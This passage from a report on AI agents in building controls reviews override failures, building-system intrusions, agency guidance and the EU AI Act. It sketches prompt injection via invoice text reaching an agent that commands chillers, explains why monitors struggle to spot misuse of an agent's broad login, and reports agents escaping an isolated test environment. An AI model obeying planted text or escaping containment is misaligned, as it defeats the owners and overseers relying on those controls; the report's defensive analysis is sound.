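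The lifts also had an unsafe default, which was to keep serving passengers as normal when they received no valid signal from the switch. The firefighters could tell that the takeover had failed, but residents on the floors above could not. A failed attempt to take over an AI agent could be equally hard to notice elsewhere in a building, so the controls should show who is in command of the equipment to everyone who relies on it.

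### Northern Virginia, 2026: a cause not yet explained

On 7 May 2026, another AWS data centre overheated, this time in Northern Virginia. AWS told customers that a "thermal event" had cut power to some of its servers, according to The Stack's *AWS outage halts Coinbase trades* (2026). The company moved traffic to its other data centres nearby, and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase had to halt trading. Wilkins reported in *Heat Death* that AWS was still bringing extra cooling capacity into service the next morning.

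These statements establish that the building lacked cooling, but not why. The original fault could have been in a chiller, a power supply, a control system or something else. AWS has not described what its staff tried or whether anything prevented them from taking control. As of July 2026 it had published no full report, so the event shows little more than that large data centres still overheat.

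### How the takeovers failed

| Case | Loss of visibility | Loss of access | Too few people | Override | Fallback state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo, 2019 | Yes, the control system had frozen | Not reported | Not reported | Purge mode failed; no test history published | Wrong in one area: cooling shut down instead of going to maximum |
| Frankfurt, 2021 | Not reported | Yes, the air was unsafe to breathe | Not reported | Staff could not reach the equipment | Wrong: air handlers stopped |
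| Near Sydney, 2023 | Late alerts to the storage and database teams | Not reported | Yes, three on site | Emergency procedure failed; water too warm for a manual restart | Wrong: five chillers stayed off and one of two standby units did not work |
| Grenfell Tower, 2017 | Not reported | Not reported | Not the reason the switch failed | Switch failed; nobody had tested it regularly | Wrong: lifts stayed in passenger service |
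| Northern Virginia, 2026 | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published | Not published |

In all four explained cases, people needed to take control because the equipment had not gone into a safe state by itself. This suggests that owners should put at least as much effort into what equipment does when commands stop as into the operator's override screen. An override is still necessary, but it is much easier to use when the equipment is already keeping the building in a tolerable condition.

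Grenfell is the only case with a published finding that nobody had regularly tested the override. The failures in Tokyo and near Sydney suggest that staff had not practised under the right conditions, though neither company has published enough to prove it. A purge test in Tokyo would have succeeded with every PLC working, and a chiller restart test near Sydney might have succeeded while the water was still cold. A useful test has to include the fault that makes the override necessary. For an AI agent, that means trying the override while the agent's server is frozen, the network is down or the agent is still sending commands.

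Time was a problem in every explained case. People can regain control only if

$$t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{reach}} + t_{\text{act}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

where the terms on the left are the times they need to notice the problem, reach the equipment and act, and the term on the right is the time before serious harm. The loss of visibility in Tokyo lengthened the work of resetting the equipment, because staff had to find out the state of each machine first. In Frankfurt, nobody could reach the equipment at all for a while. Near Sydney, the warming water set a deadline that came well before the halls themselves had to shut down.

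An AI agent could also reduce the time before harm without anyone noticing. If one chiller gradually weakens, a good agent will run the others harder to keep the rooms at their setpoints. The temperatures will look normal, but the plant will have less spare capacity when another machine stops. An operator therefore needs to see how hard the equipment is working as well as the room temperatures.

### Why published reports are a biased sample

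Companies rarely publish anything about a fault that staff fixed before customers noticed. Suppose 1,000 cooling controls fail in a year and operators take over successfully in 990 cases. If companies report only the other ten, every published case will be a failed takeover, even though operators succeeded 99% of the time.

Even serious outages do not always lead to a full report. AWS promises a public summary when an event has a broad and significant effect on customers and meets certain other conditions, such as a total power failure. In July 2026 its list had 18 summaries going back to 2011, and neither the Frankfurt nor the Northern Virginia event was on it. The Tokyo event is much better documented than either, which may make frozen controllers seem more typical than they are. Publication can also be slow. Data Center Knowledge's *AWS Outage Aftermath* noted that AWS had issued no report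 30 days after an outage in December 2021.

Companies also write most of these accounts themselves. AWS and Microsoft know their own equipment best, and both admitted embarrassing failures, but they chose which details to include. AWS's summary did not name the supplier whose software contained the Tokyo bug, so other owners could not use it to check whether they had the same product. The Grenfell inquiry was independent and took more than seven years, but an investigation on that scale usually follows only a disaster.

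Ordinary buildings are probably the least represented in accident and outage reports. When an office overheats because nobody can override its controls, the staff go home and the maintenance contractor writes a few lines in a job record. An AI agent's mistakes in the same office would be just as easy to overlook unless the owner logs every attempt to take control, including successful ones.

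## Break-ins through building contractors and building systems

Operators who lose control of a building system to an intruder need the same switches, staff and fallback controls as they would after a fault. Someone who steals a login can do whatever that account has permission to do, so past break-ins also give some idea of what is at stake when an AI agent has its own login.

### The Target breach

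In late 2013, criminals stole the details of about 40 million credit and debit cards from the US retailer Target, along with contact details for up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a report by the Senate Commerce Committee's majority staff, doesn't support the common description of the breach as hackers getting in through the air conditioning.

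The attackers reportedly first stole login details from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor in Pennsylvania. Fazio had remote access to Target's network for electronic billing, submitting contracts and managing projects. A former member of Target's security team thought the login was probably for the billing system, which Target had probably not fully isolated from the rest of its network. The published accounts do not explain how the attackers then reached the payment terminals in the stores. Nothing in the staff report shows that they passed through heating or cooling equipment or sent it a command.

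A contractor in another trade, such as cleaning, would therefore have been just as useful to the attackers if it had the same billing account. Securing only the air-conditioning controls after the breach would have left the same weakness open. According to a former manager at Target, the company rarely asked its smaller contractors for a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone. Target had nevertheless passed an assessment against the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before the attackers entered.

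The committee's staff relied on press reports and outside experts, and warned that the complete story might not be known until Target finished its own forensic investigation. The account of the contractor's login is one of the weaker parts, because it comes partly from former employees and unnamed investigators.

### Alerts that drew no response

The attackers first entered Target's network on 12 November. Around 28 November, the company's antivirus software detected malicious behaviour involving one of its servers. On 30 November, a separate intrusion-detection system raised an urgent alert about the same server. It raised more alerts on 2 December, the day the stolen card data began to leave the network. The security team did not act on these alerts. Target learned of the breach on 12 December, when the US Justice Department contacted the company.

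The evidence does not show that this was alarm fatigue, although it looks like it. The Senate Commerce Committee report says only that staff could have taken the alert for a false positive "if the system was frequently alarming". It doesn't give the number of alerts the team received, how many were false, or whether the team had responded faster before. Researchers who studied hospital nurses had to collect such figures before they could link slow responses to useless alarms.

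Explanations other than alarm fatigue fit the Target breach equally well. The alert had a generic name, "malware.binary", from which staff could not tell which server mattered or why. Someone may have read it and misjudged it, or each person may have assumed that a colleague was dealing with it. Real intrusions are rare, so a flood of false alerts is plausible. But an owner who treats Target as proof of alarm fatigue might cut the number of alerts when the real fault was that nobody was assigned to answer them.

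Target's intrusion-detection system could have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. The report doesn't explain why. Security teams sometimes prefer to make that decision themselves because automatic deletion can remove a legitimate program by mistake, which in a plant room could stop a working air handler. But they then have to decide in time, and Target's staff had about two days between the first urgent alert and the first loss of data.

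### Two apartment blocks in Finland

In the autumn of 2016, two apartment blocks in Lappeenranta, south-east Finland, lost their heating and hot water after a flood of internet traffic overwhelmed the controllers. Metropolitan.fi's *DDoS attack halts heating in Finland amidst winter* reports that the controllers responded by restarting repeatedly, so the heating never ran. The maintenance staff could not tell what was wrong, because they had little or no training in network attacks.

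Viestintävirasto's *Tietoturvan vuosi 2016* (2017), the Finnish communications regulator's review of the year, describes the residents' loss of heat as an accidental result of an attack on someone outside Finland. The attackers were using the heating controllers only as a tool, and the extra traffic overloaded the controllers. News reports generally described the incident as an attack on the heating.

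Accounts of the outage's length differ a good deal. Simo Rounela, who ran the company that managed both blocks, estimated that the attack lasted from late October to 3 November. Nextgov's *Cyberattack Leaves Finnish Apartment Dwellers in the Cold* (2016) has the buildings without heat only from 3 to 4 November. The difference matters because a heavy building cools slowly. If nothing heats it, its temperature after *t* hours is roughly

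$$T(t) = T_{\text{out}} + (T_0 - T_{\text{out}})\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

where *T*₀ is the starting temperature and τ is a time constant, perhaps 100 hours for a concrete block. Starting at 21°C with freezing air outside, the flats would be at about 16.5°C after one day and 4°C after a week. Residents, cookers and sunshine would keep them somewhat warmer than that. A day without heating is unpleasant, but after a week people would probably have had to move out. None of these accounts mentions anyone doing so, which fits a shorter or partial loss of heat, or mild weather, better than a full week with none.

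Staff could not fix the problem remotely, because the remote connection had failed too. IBTimes UK's *Hackers leave Finnish residents cold after DDoS attack knocks out heating* reports that they went to the buildings and disconnected the controllers from the internet, after which the heating worked normally. The Hacker News' *DDoS Attack Takes Down Central Heating System Amidst Winter In Finland* (2016) adds that the company ran the heating manually for a time and later reconnected the controllers behind a firewall. It also quotes the company's warning that more than 90% of remote systems in terraced houses and larger buildings would send no alarm if the heat went off. The company did not say how it got that figure. If it is roughly right, many residents would be the first to notice a failure.

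The Lappeenranta case is the clearest evidence that network traffic alone can stop a building's heating. DoD's advice that controllers should keep working from local measurements would not have been enough there. The controllers had their own sensors and program, but the program ran on the same processor that had to handle the network traffic.

### Owners locked out in Germany

In October 2021, a German engineering firm asked the security company Limes Security for help with an office building whose controls it could no longer operate. The devices used KNX, a building-automation standard common in Europe. Dark Reading's *Lights Out* (2021) reports that intruders had wiped about three-quarters of the building's hundreds of devices, which included light switches, motion detectors and shutter controllers. The intruders had then locked the devices with their own password, using a feature meant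 to prevent unauthorized access.

For several weeks, people in the building turned the lights on and off at the central circuit breakers. Ampere News' *Cyber crooks are hacking the lights and heating* (2022) reports that the operators had also lost control of the heating and ventilation. A dentist in the building could not treat patients because the compressed air that drives the drills had stopped. A list of the building's critical systems might easily have left out the dentist's reliance on compressed air.

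The manufacturers told the engineering firm that the password could not be recovered. Limes Security eventually recovered it, and the firm then had the building running again within about 30 minutes. It was lucky that the intruders had used the same password for every device. If the passwords had been different, the owner might have found it quicker to replace the hardware.

Nobody has established who did this or why. The intruders left no ransom note, and the devices kept no logs. By November 2022 the investigators knew of at least 20 buildings with similar lockouts, although they said new cases had become less frequent. The managers of one of these buildings believed the intruders had used a network connection that contractors installed for the construction phase and forgot to remove at handover.

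The lockouts have continued in some form. On 15 July 2026, CISA (2026) added the KNX weakness to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to exploit, citing evidence of active exploitation. Inside Lighting's *U.S. Issues Cybersecurity Warning for Building Automation Protocol* (2026) reports that federal agencies had until 29 July to protect their systems. No software patch exists, because the weakness is in the standard. Internet scans still find more than 16,000 potentially vulnerable KNX systems, mostly in Germany, Austria and Switzerland.

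These sources don't show how many buildings intruders have locked recently. CISA's listing requires evidence of exploitation but gives no count, and the figure of 16,000 covers all exposed systems, whether or not they were attacked. Inside Lighting says the attacks "never stopped", which is a stronger claim than the listing makes.

### District heating in Lviv

The break-in that disrupted heating most happened in Ukraine, in freezing weather. In Sykhiv, a district of Lviv with about 100,000 residents, 324 heating points stopped at 2 a.m. on 23 January 2024. Heating points transfer heat from the district heating network to buildings. According to *A residential area in Lviv was left without heating* (Omelchenko, 2024), the utility's employees had 175 of the heating points working again by 9:30 a.m.

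That is about 23 an hour. At that rate the work would have finished by about 4 p.m., but the utility estimated 9 p.m., according to LB.ua's *Lviv neighbourhood left without heating, hot water by hacker attack* (2024). UNN's *In Lviv, hot water and heating have been restored* reports that by the next morning every building had heating and 98% had hot water, with the rest due that day. The slower finish suggests that the last heating points were harder to restart, though none of the reports explains how staff restarted them.

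The security company Dragos investigated the attack with help from Ukraine's security service. Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) found in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems* that the intruders had made the heating controllers report false measurements, so the system ran incorrectly. The operators also could no longer monitor the affected controllers. The intruders did not try to destroy the equipment. They may have had access to the utility's network since April 2023, nine months before the attack. The utility had not adequately separated its router, management servers and heating controllers from one another.

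Published accounts of the damage disagree. Graham and colleagues say the attack affected more than 600 apartment buildings and took almost two days to fix. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* (2024) gives the figure as 600 households and quotes the security service as saying the utility "quickly neutralized" the consequences. Six hundred households would mean about two flats for each stopped heating point, which is hard to believe in a district of apartment blocks. The accounts of the duration are easier to reconcile, because heating was back after a little over a day and hot water may have taken nearly two to return fully.

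False measurements are especially a problem for anyone trying to take manual control. In Tokyo, AWS's staff knew that their monitoring had frozen. An operator whose screen shows plausible but wrong temperatures has no such warning, and may make things worse by correcting a fault that does not exist. An AI agent reading the same controllers would have the same problem. Both would need an independent check, such as separately connected thermometers or residents' complaints.

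| Case | What intruders reached | Effect on the building | Duration | How people recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, 2013 | Payment terminals, after stealing a contractor's login | None reported | About a month inside the network | Removed the malware after an outside warning |
| Lappeenranta, 2016 | Heating controllers in two blocks | No heating or hot water | From a day to about a week; accounts differ | Went to site, disconnected the controllers from the internet, ran the heating manually |
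| Germany, 2021 | Most automation devices in an office building | No normal control of lights, shutters, heating or ventilation | Several weeks | Used circuit breakers, then recovered the password |
| Lviv, 2024 | District-heating controllers | 324 heating points stopped | About a day for heating, longer for some hot water | Staff restarted the heating points |

In the three cases that reached building services, recovery depended on people who could get to the equipment and run at least part of it without the network. An owner can test this by unplugging the building's outside connection on a cold working day, with engineers standing by.

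### Access that outlasts the job

Contractors need access to buildings, but much of the risk comes from access that is wider than the job requires or continues after it ends. Target's contractor had more access than it needed to send bills. In the second KNX case, the forgotten connection was no longer needed once the builders left. A list of every outside account and connection, each with a named owner and an end date, would have exposed it.

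The KNX Association advises installers to set the device password, record it and give it to the building's owner, according to Inside Lighting. If the installer never sets a password, an intruder can set one and lock the owner out. The owner may also be locked out if the installer sets a password and goes out of business without handing it over, since CISA notes that people often cannot reset this password without entering the current one. The same applies to an AI vendor that holds the only administrator account for a building's controls. The owner should keep a working copy of every such credential somewhere that does not depend on the vendor or the building's network, and should test it once a year.

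### What an AI agent's credentials would add

No AI agent is known to have played a part in any of these four break-ins, so the risk that an agent's login would add can only be inferred. It would probably change how much an intruder could reach with a stolen login, how easily anyone would notice the misuse, and whether the intruder would need to steal the login at all.

An agent that coordinates a whole building needs wider permissions than most contractors. A chiller technician may need access to three machines, whereas the agent may need to read thousands of points and write to hundreds, across heating, ventilation and perhaps access control. Anyone who steals the agent's login gets the same access. However, the agent can adjust temperatures without permission to change a controller's program or password. An intruder with such a limited login could make the building uncomfortable but could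 not lock its owner out the way intruders did in Germany.

A vendor may also hold logins for many buildings. Suppose 200 owners each use a separate contractor, and each contractor has a 1% chance each year of having its login stolen. On average, thieves get into two buildings a year, and in more than 99 years out of 100 they get into six or fewer. Now suppose all 200 owners use one AI vendor with the same 1% chance. The average is still two buildings a year, but there is now a 1% chance each year that thieves get into all 200 at once. Recovery would then be much harder, because engineers who could restart six buildings by hand in a day could not restart 200. A large vendor may well protect its logins better than a small contractor. Giving each building its own login, stored separately, would also remove much of the shared risk.

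Misuse of an agent's login would also be hard to spot. MITRE ATT&CK's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024), an entry in a public catalogue of attacks, records that the intruders in Lviv disrupted the heating with "legitimate" commands, meaning ones that the controllers normally accept. A BACnet controller likewise carries out any valid command at a sufficient priority level, whoever sent it. Intruders can sometimes be detected by where they use a login. The Senate Commerce Committee report suggests that a security analyst could watch for a contractor's login in an unrelated part of the network, although the attackers had probably stopped using Fazio's by then. That check works because a billing account has no reason to connect to a payment terminal, but it would help less with an agent that manages the whole building, since the agent has a reason to use almost any of the building's controls.

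The number of commands also makes monitoring harder. The learned controller that Luo and colleagues tested set 3,456 commands a day, so a monitoring program that wrongly flagged 1% of them would raise about 35 false alarms a day. By contrast, a technician who changes ten setpoints a month leaves a record that a manager can read in a minute.

Owners can recover some of that context by splitting the agent's work between several accounts. One account might only read data, another might change comfort setpoints on the office floors between 6 a.m. and 8 p.m., and a third might command the chillers. A chiller command from the office account would then stand out. An agent can also keep a complete log on a separate server, which the investigators in Germany lacked. The agent could even make the building safer if one closely limited account replaced a password that five contractors had shared for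 years.

The third change applies mainly to agents built on language models, which may follow instructions hidden in text. An intruder might then not need the agent's login. Target's contractor could submit bills and contracts, but that access alone could not operate a chiller. Suppose, though, that an owner connects one agent to both the invoice system and the chillers so that it can check a repair bill against the machine's history. Anyone who can submit an invoice can then send text to the software that controls the chillers. Separating the two networks would not help much, because the agent has permission to work on both. Using a separate agent for each system would largely prevent this attack, provided that only fixed fields such as dates and part numbers pass between them.

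The response to a break-in would also have to change. Changing a stolen password shuts the thief out, provided the thief has made no other way in, but it doesn't stop an agent that is following planted text, because the agent will be given the new password. Staff would have to suspend the agent, clear the commands it had left in the controllers, and check each setpoint it could write to against a list of normal values. They should be able to do this without the vendor's help, since the intruder may be in the vendor's systems too.

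## What official guidance and law say about limits, monitoring and override

Most official advice on AI agents in operational technology comes from cybersecurity agencies, and it is voluntary. The European Union's AI Act is binding, but its strictest duties will cover few building uses and do not start until December 2027. Owners of ordinary buildings must therefore decide for themselves whether an agent may only advise, may act after approval, or may act alone within limits.

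### The allied agencies' advice

CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and seven other agencies published the most detailed guidance in December 2025, for owners of critical infrastructure. Their definition of operational technology includes building management systems, fire control and door access, so the guidance suits buildings well. But it is voluntary, and most owners of office blocks probably don't think of themselves as running critical infrastructure. They would have to follow it only if a contract, insurer or regulator required it.

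The agencies advise owners to limit AI's active control of equipment when no human is in the loop, for safety and because AI may respond too slowly. Where AI is changing control logic, they suggest involving a person based on safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state. They do not ask for approval of every command. For example, an agent might adjust the boiler water between 60°C and 70°C on its own, but need approval to start a second boiler or to continue when a separate thermometer's reading differs from the main one's by more than 3°C.

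They are stricter about large language models, which they say "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology because the models can produce plausible but false answers. Letting a language model decide whether to run a fan during a fire would go against this advice, even if the model's actions were limited.

Every process that uses AI should also be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies want owners to set thresholds for leaving AI control but give no figures. In an office, control might return to the ordinary schedule if a room has been more than 2°C from its setpoint for 30 minutes, if no valid command has arrived for 15 minutes, or if the agent has tried to exceed its limits three times in a day.

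The owner also needs a rule for resuming AI control. Otherwise the agent could lose control at 10:00, regain it at 10:30 after the schedule has corrected the temperature, and repeat the same mistake all day. A lockout that only a person can lift, like the one in the chiller-plant trials by Luo and colleagues, prevents this.

CISA and its partners also want emergency procedures to explain how to bypass or replace the AI. They advise owners to agree with the vendor in advance that the operator will control when AI features are on, and that the vendor will tell customers if it finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. They also advise owners to ask beforehand whether the product can run without a constant connection to the vendor's cloud.

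### Logs, monitoring and data paths

The agencies want logs to identify an agent separately from people and ordinary machines. If an agent uses the facilities manager's account to set a hospital ward to 15°C at 3 a.m., the log attributes the change to the manager. The owner also can't count how often staff reversed the agent's decisions, because the decisions and the reversals appear under the same name. BACnet's newer record of who issued each command has the same weakness if the agent and the operators send commands through one shared gateway.

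A useful log includes the agent's inputs as well as its outputs, with timestamps. If it shows only an output, such as "15°C", an investigator can't tell whether the agent chose badly or responded sensibly to a broken sensor.

CISA and its partners give statistical process control, which flags outputs outside their normal spread, as an example of monitoring. If an agent's supply-air setpoints average 14°C with a standard deviation of 0.5°C, a common rule flags anything below 12.5°C or above 15.5°C. Even when nothing is wrong, about 0.27% of normally distributed values fall outside that range. An agent sending one setpoint every five minutes would therefore cause about five false alerts a week, and one controlling 100 such setpoints nearly 80 a day. The agencies ask owners to compare the expected false alarms with the number of real faults.

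This method can miss slow drift if the software keeps recalculating what is normal. The owner can avoid this by setting the normal range from a fixed period when the building was known to be running well, which fits the agencies' advice to keep a record of a "known good state".

The agencies prefer designs in which the building pushes data out to the AI, without giving the AI standing access to the control network. This is enough for an agent that only advises. If the agent also issues commands, the owner can have it leave proposed setpoints in a holding area outside the control network. A small program inside the building then collects them, checks them against fixed limits and writes them to the controllers. Someone who stole the agent's login could still propose a bad setpoint within the limits but could not use the login to explore the network.

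### Later guidance on agents

On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026) announced *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In its summary, *Multi-Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown describes it as these countries' first cybersecurity guidance specifically on agents powered by large language models. In its notice, CISA lists risks including privilege escalation (an agent or intruder gaining more access than intended), emergent behaviours and gaps in accountability.

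PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption* (2026) reports that the Five Eyes agencies recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never giving them broad or unrestricted access to critical systems. The May guidance concerns IT environments, so it supplements the December advice on physical equipment. An agent that proposes office setpoints would fit both documents, but one that can command a whole building's ventilation, chillers and doors would be hard to reconcile with the May guidance, even if each command were modest.

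Although the guidance is voluntary, it may carry more weight over time. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026), another law firm's summary, advises organisations to anticipate growing compliance expectations and to keep records of how they reduced the risks. After an accident, an owner might have to explain why it ignored the advice.

### Which building uses the EU AI Act could cover

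The AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. An AI system in a building can qualify if it is a product regulated by certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product. It can also qualify if it is a safety component in essential infrastructure, which includes power, gas, water and heating networks, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure.

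The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and clarified what a safety component is. The term covers AI intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, and AI whose failure would endanger them. AI used only for comfort, convenience or efficiency counts only if its failure would endanger health and safety. A vendor therefore can't avoid the rules just by calling a product an energy optimiser. The new rule on failures mentions only health and safety, which leaves some doubt about failures that damage only property, such as an agent letting a data hall overheat, which could ruin the servers.

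The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) say that AI that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance may be a safety component, even though its purpose is to save energy, because a fault could produce carbon monoxide or cause a fire or explosion. AI that only schedules heating around a household's habits is not a safety component if a failure would at worst cause discomfort or higher bills. A failure of the same scheduling software could endanger care home residents in winter, but the software would be high-risk under the product rules only if it also met the other conditions in those rules.

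Lifts are another likely case. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives the example of AI that controls when lift doors close. The AI may be meant to improve efficiency, but a malfunction could injure someone.

The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* lists AI that controls fire alarms in cloud computing centres as high-risk. It excludes from that category a tool that predicts maintenance needs on gas pipelines, partly because the existing safety systems work independently of the tool. Keeping interlocks separate from an agent may therefore have legal as well as engineering advantages.

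The Commission's distinction is less clear for tools that help operators make decisions. It lists software that detects anomalies in electricity grids as high-risk when the software supports decisions about critical functions, but not when it finds anomalies for an operator to check. A tool that ranks alarms for a district-heating operator could fit either description.

The draft would cover few buildings as infrastructure. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that the organisation using the AI must have been designated a "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. The same fire-alarm software could therefore be high-risk in one data centre but not in another next door, although a fire would be just as dangerous in both.

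Separate rules on biometrics cover door systems that recognise faces or fingerprints. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft's high-risk area includes remote identification without a person's active participation but excludes identification that the person knowingly takes part in, such as at a sensor by the door. A fingerprint reader would probably not be high-risk, but cameras that identify people as they cross a lobby could be.

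An AI system can still be classed as high-risk even if a person approves its actions, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas's summary of the draft guidelines. The Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy, and the draft's examples may change.

### What the Act requires, and when

Article 14 of the Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output and remain aware that they may trust that output too much. They must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system in a safe state. The 2026 amendments did not change this article, although the Commission may limit its application where other product laws give at least equal protection.

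The requirement for a safe state matters in buildings because a stop button that halts an agent but leaves its last bad setpoint in force would arguably not meet it. The Act is weaker on whether people will notice a problem in practice, since an operator who knows about over-trust can still approve a request without reading it after handling dozens that day.

High-risk systems must also record events automatically, and both the provider and the organisation using the system must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Six months is short for seasonal equipment. If an agent mishandles the heating in January, staff may not investigate until the following winter, so it makes sense to keep the logs for at least a year. The organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

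These duties apply from 2 December 2027 to infrastructure and biometric systems, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Many were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that took effect six days earlier delayed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly. The exemption covers later units of the same type and model, so a vendor could install an unchanged 2027 agent in a new building in 2030. Vendors that often replace the language model inside their agent may have to argue over whether this is a significant change. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, which could affect public hospitals.

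The amendments removed machinery, which may include chillers and large fans, from the group of products to which most of the Act's high-risk duties apply directly. The Commission must instead add matching requirements to the EU's machinery rules, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

AI providers and organisations that use AI, including in ordinary buildings, must already take measures to support the AI literacy of the staff who operate it. They do not have to guarantee any particular level of knowledge.

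### The case for advice only

Neubauer and colleagues favour advisory, human-supervised roles for language models in heating and ventilation, and use their four responsibility boundaries to separate these roles from autonomous ones. They consider a merely plausible answer inadequate because heating and ventilation systems are subject to physical, timing and safety constraints. They cite a study in which several agents working together gave different recommendations from one run to the next. They also point out that opaque systems make liability and audit requirements harder to meet. Honeywell is also keeping its agents advisory for now.

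The main objection to relying on advice is that it saves nothing until someone acts on it. How much of the savings an owner loses depends on how often the best setting changes. People in the Yokohama office entered settings by hand every two hours, and electricity use still fell. Manual entry would not work for controllers that send new commands every five minutes, like those at Google and in the chiller-plant trials.

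### The case for approval

CISA and its partners favour human approval for critical decisions, arguing that operators can add context, catch errors and stay in practice for emergencies. NSA (2025) highlights human approval in its summary of their guidance.

But approving each command is slow. An operator who spent ten seconds on each of the 3,456 daily commands from Luo's controller would need 9.6 hours a day. Approval can also become routine, as Anthropic's experiment suggests. Operators could approve one plan each morning instead, but the agent would then need limits on what it could do under that plan.

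### The case for autonomy inside fixed limits

Google and DeepMind let their system control data-centre cooling directly, with safeguards that included two checks of each command and a human override. Direct control saves labour and lets the equipment respond to conditions every few minutes. Software also applies the same checks to every command, however many there are.

However, fixed limits may not catch a harmful combination of permitted settings. The cooling that an air system delivers is roughly proportional to

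$$v\,(T_{\text{room}} - T_{\text{supply}})$$

where *v* is the airflow as a fraction of its maximum and the temperatures are those of the room and the supply air. Suppose a room is at 24°C and needs 4 units of cooling on this scale. The agent may reduce the airflow to 40% and raise the supply air to 18°C.

| Airflow | Supply air | Cooling delivered | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14°C | 8.0 | Yes |
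| 40% | 14°C | 4.0 | Just |
| 80% | 18°C | 4.8 | Yes |
| 40% | 18°C | 2.4 | No |

Both settings in the last row are within their limits, but together they provide only 60% of the cooling the room needs. An engineer who foresaw this could limit the combination. But a controller with 12 settings has 66 possible pairs and 220 possible groups of three, and few engineers would check them all.

A limit on the result can catch combinations that nobody foresaw. For example, control could return to the conventional system if the room stays above 26°C for 15 minutes, whatever the cause. This works in an office, which warms slowly. In an isolation room, containment can fail as soon as the fan stops, so an interlock has to block the command to stop it before it takes effect.

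The evaluation group METR reported that OpenAI agents got out of a supposedly isolated test environment in July 2026. That escape is a reason to enforce critical limits in wiring or controllers that an agent cannot change, rather than through software permissions alone.

### An office setpoint, a door and a smoke fan

| Task | Advice only | Action after approval | Autonomy inside fixed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
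| Set an office to 20°C | The agent suggests 20°C and an operator enters it | The agent sends 20°C after an operator accepts | The agent chooses any value from 19°C to 23°C |
| Unlock a door | The agent shows a guard the request and the guard unlocks the door | The agent unlocks that door briefly after the guard confirms | The agent unlocks listed low-risk doors, at set hours, for people already authorised |
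| Run a fan that also controls smoke | The agent suggests speeds for everyday ventilation | The agent changes the everyday speed after approval | The agent adjusts the everyday speed within limits |

For the office setpoint, the choice mainly affects energy savings and staff time. A bad value within the range would cause mild discomfort, and an operator or the fallback controller could correct it. Fixed limits are probably enough, and asking someone to approve every half-degree change would take attention away from decisions that need it more.

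A mistake with the door is harder to undo, because locking it again does not remove someone who has already entered. The risk also depends on who is outside, which a numerical limit cannot account for. Approval works better here because a guard can look at the person, and there may be few enough requests to check properly. Thirty requests a day at 20 seconds each would take ten minutes. Autonomy offers little benefit, since a badge reader can already admit authorised people at set hours without AI. Under any of the three arrangements, the agent should not be able to keep an emergency exit locked.

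The smoke fan needs the same rule under all three. Once the fire system detects smoke, it or the firefighters take over and the agent's commands no longer have any effect. The agent's everyday limits must also stop applying then. A range of 40% to 80% may be sensible for ventilation, but the fire system may need to stop the fan or run it at full speed.

AI that controlled the fan during a fire would fit the EU AI Act's definition of a safety component. But in an ordinary office block, it could fall outside the high-risk class if no product law on the Act's list required a third-party assessment of the equipment. The local fire code would then be a more important limit on the agent than the Act.
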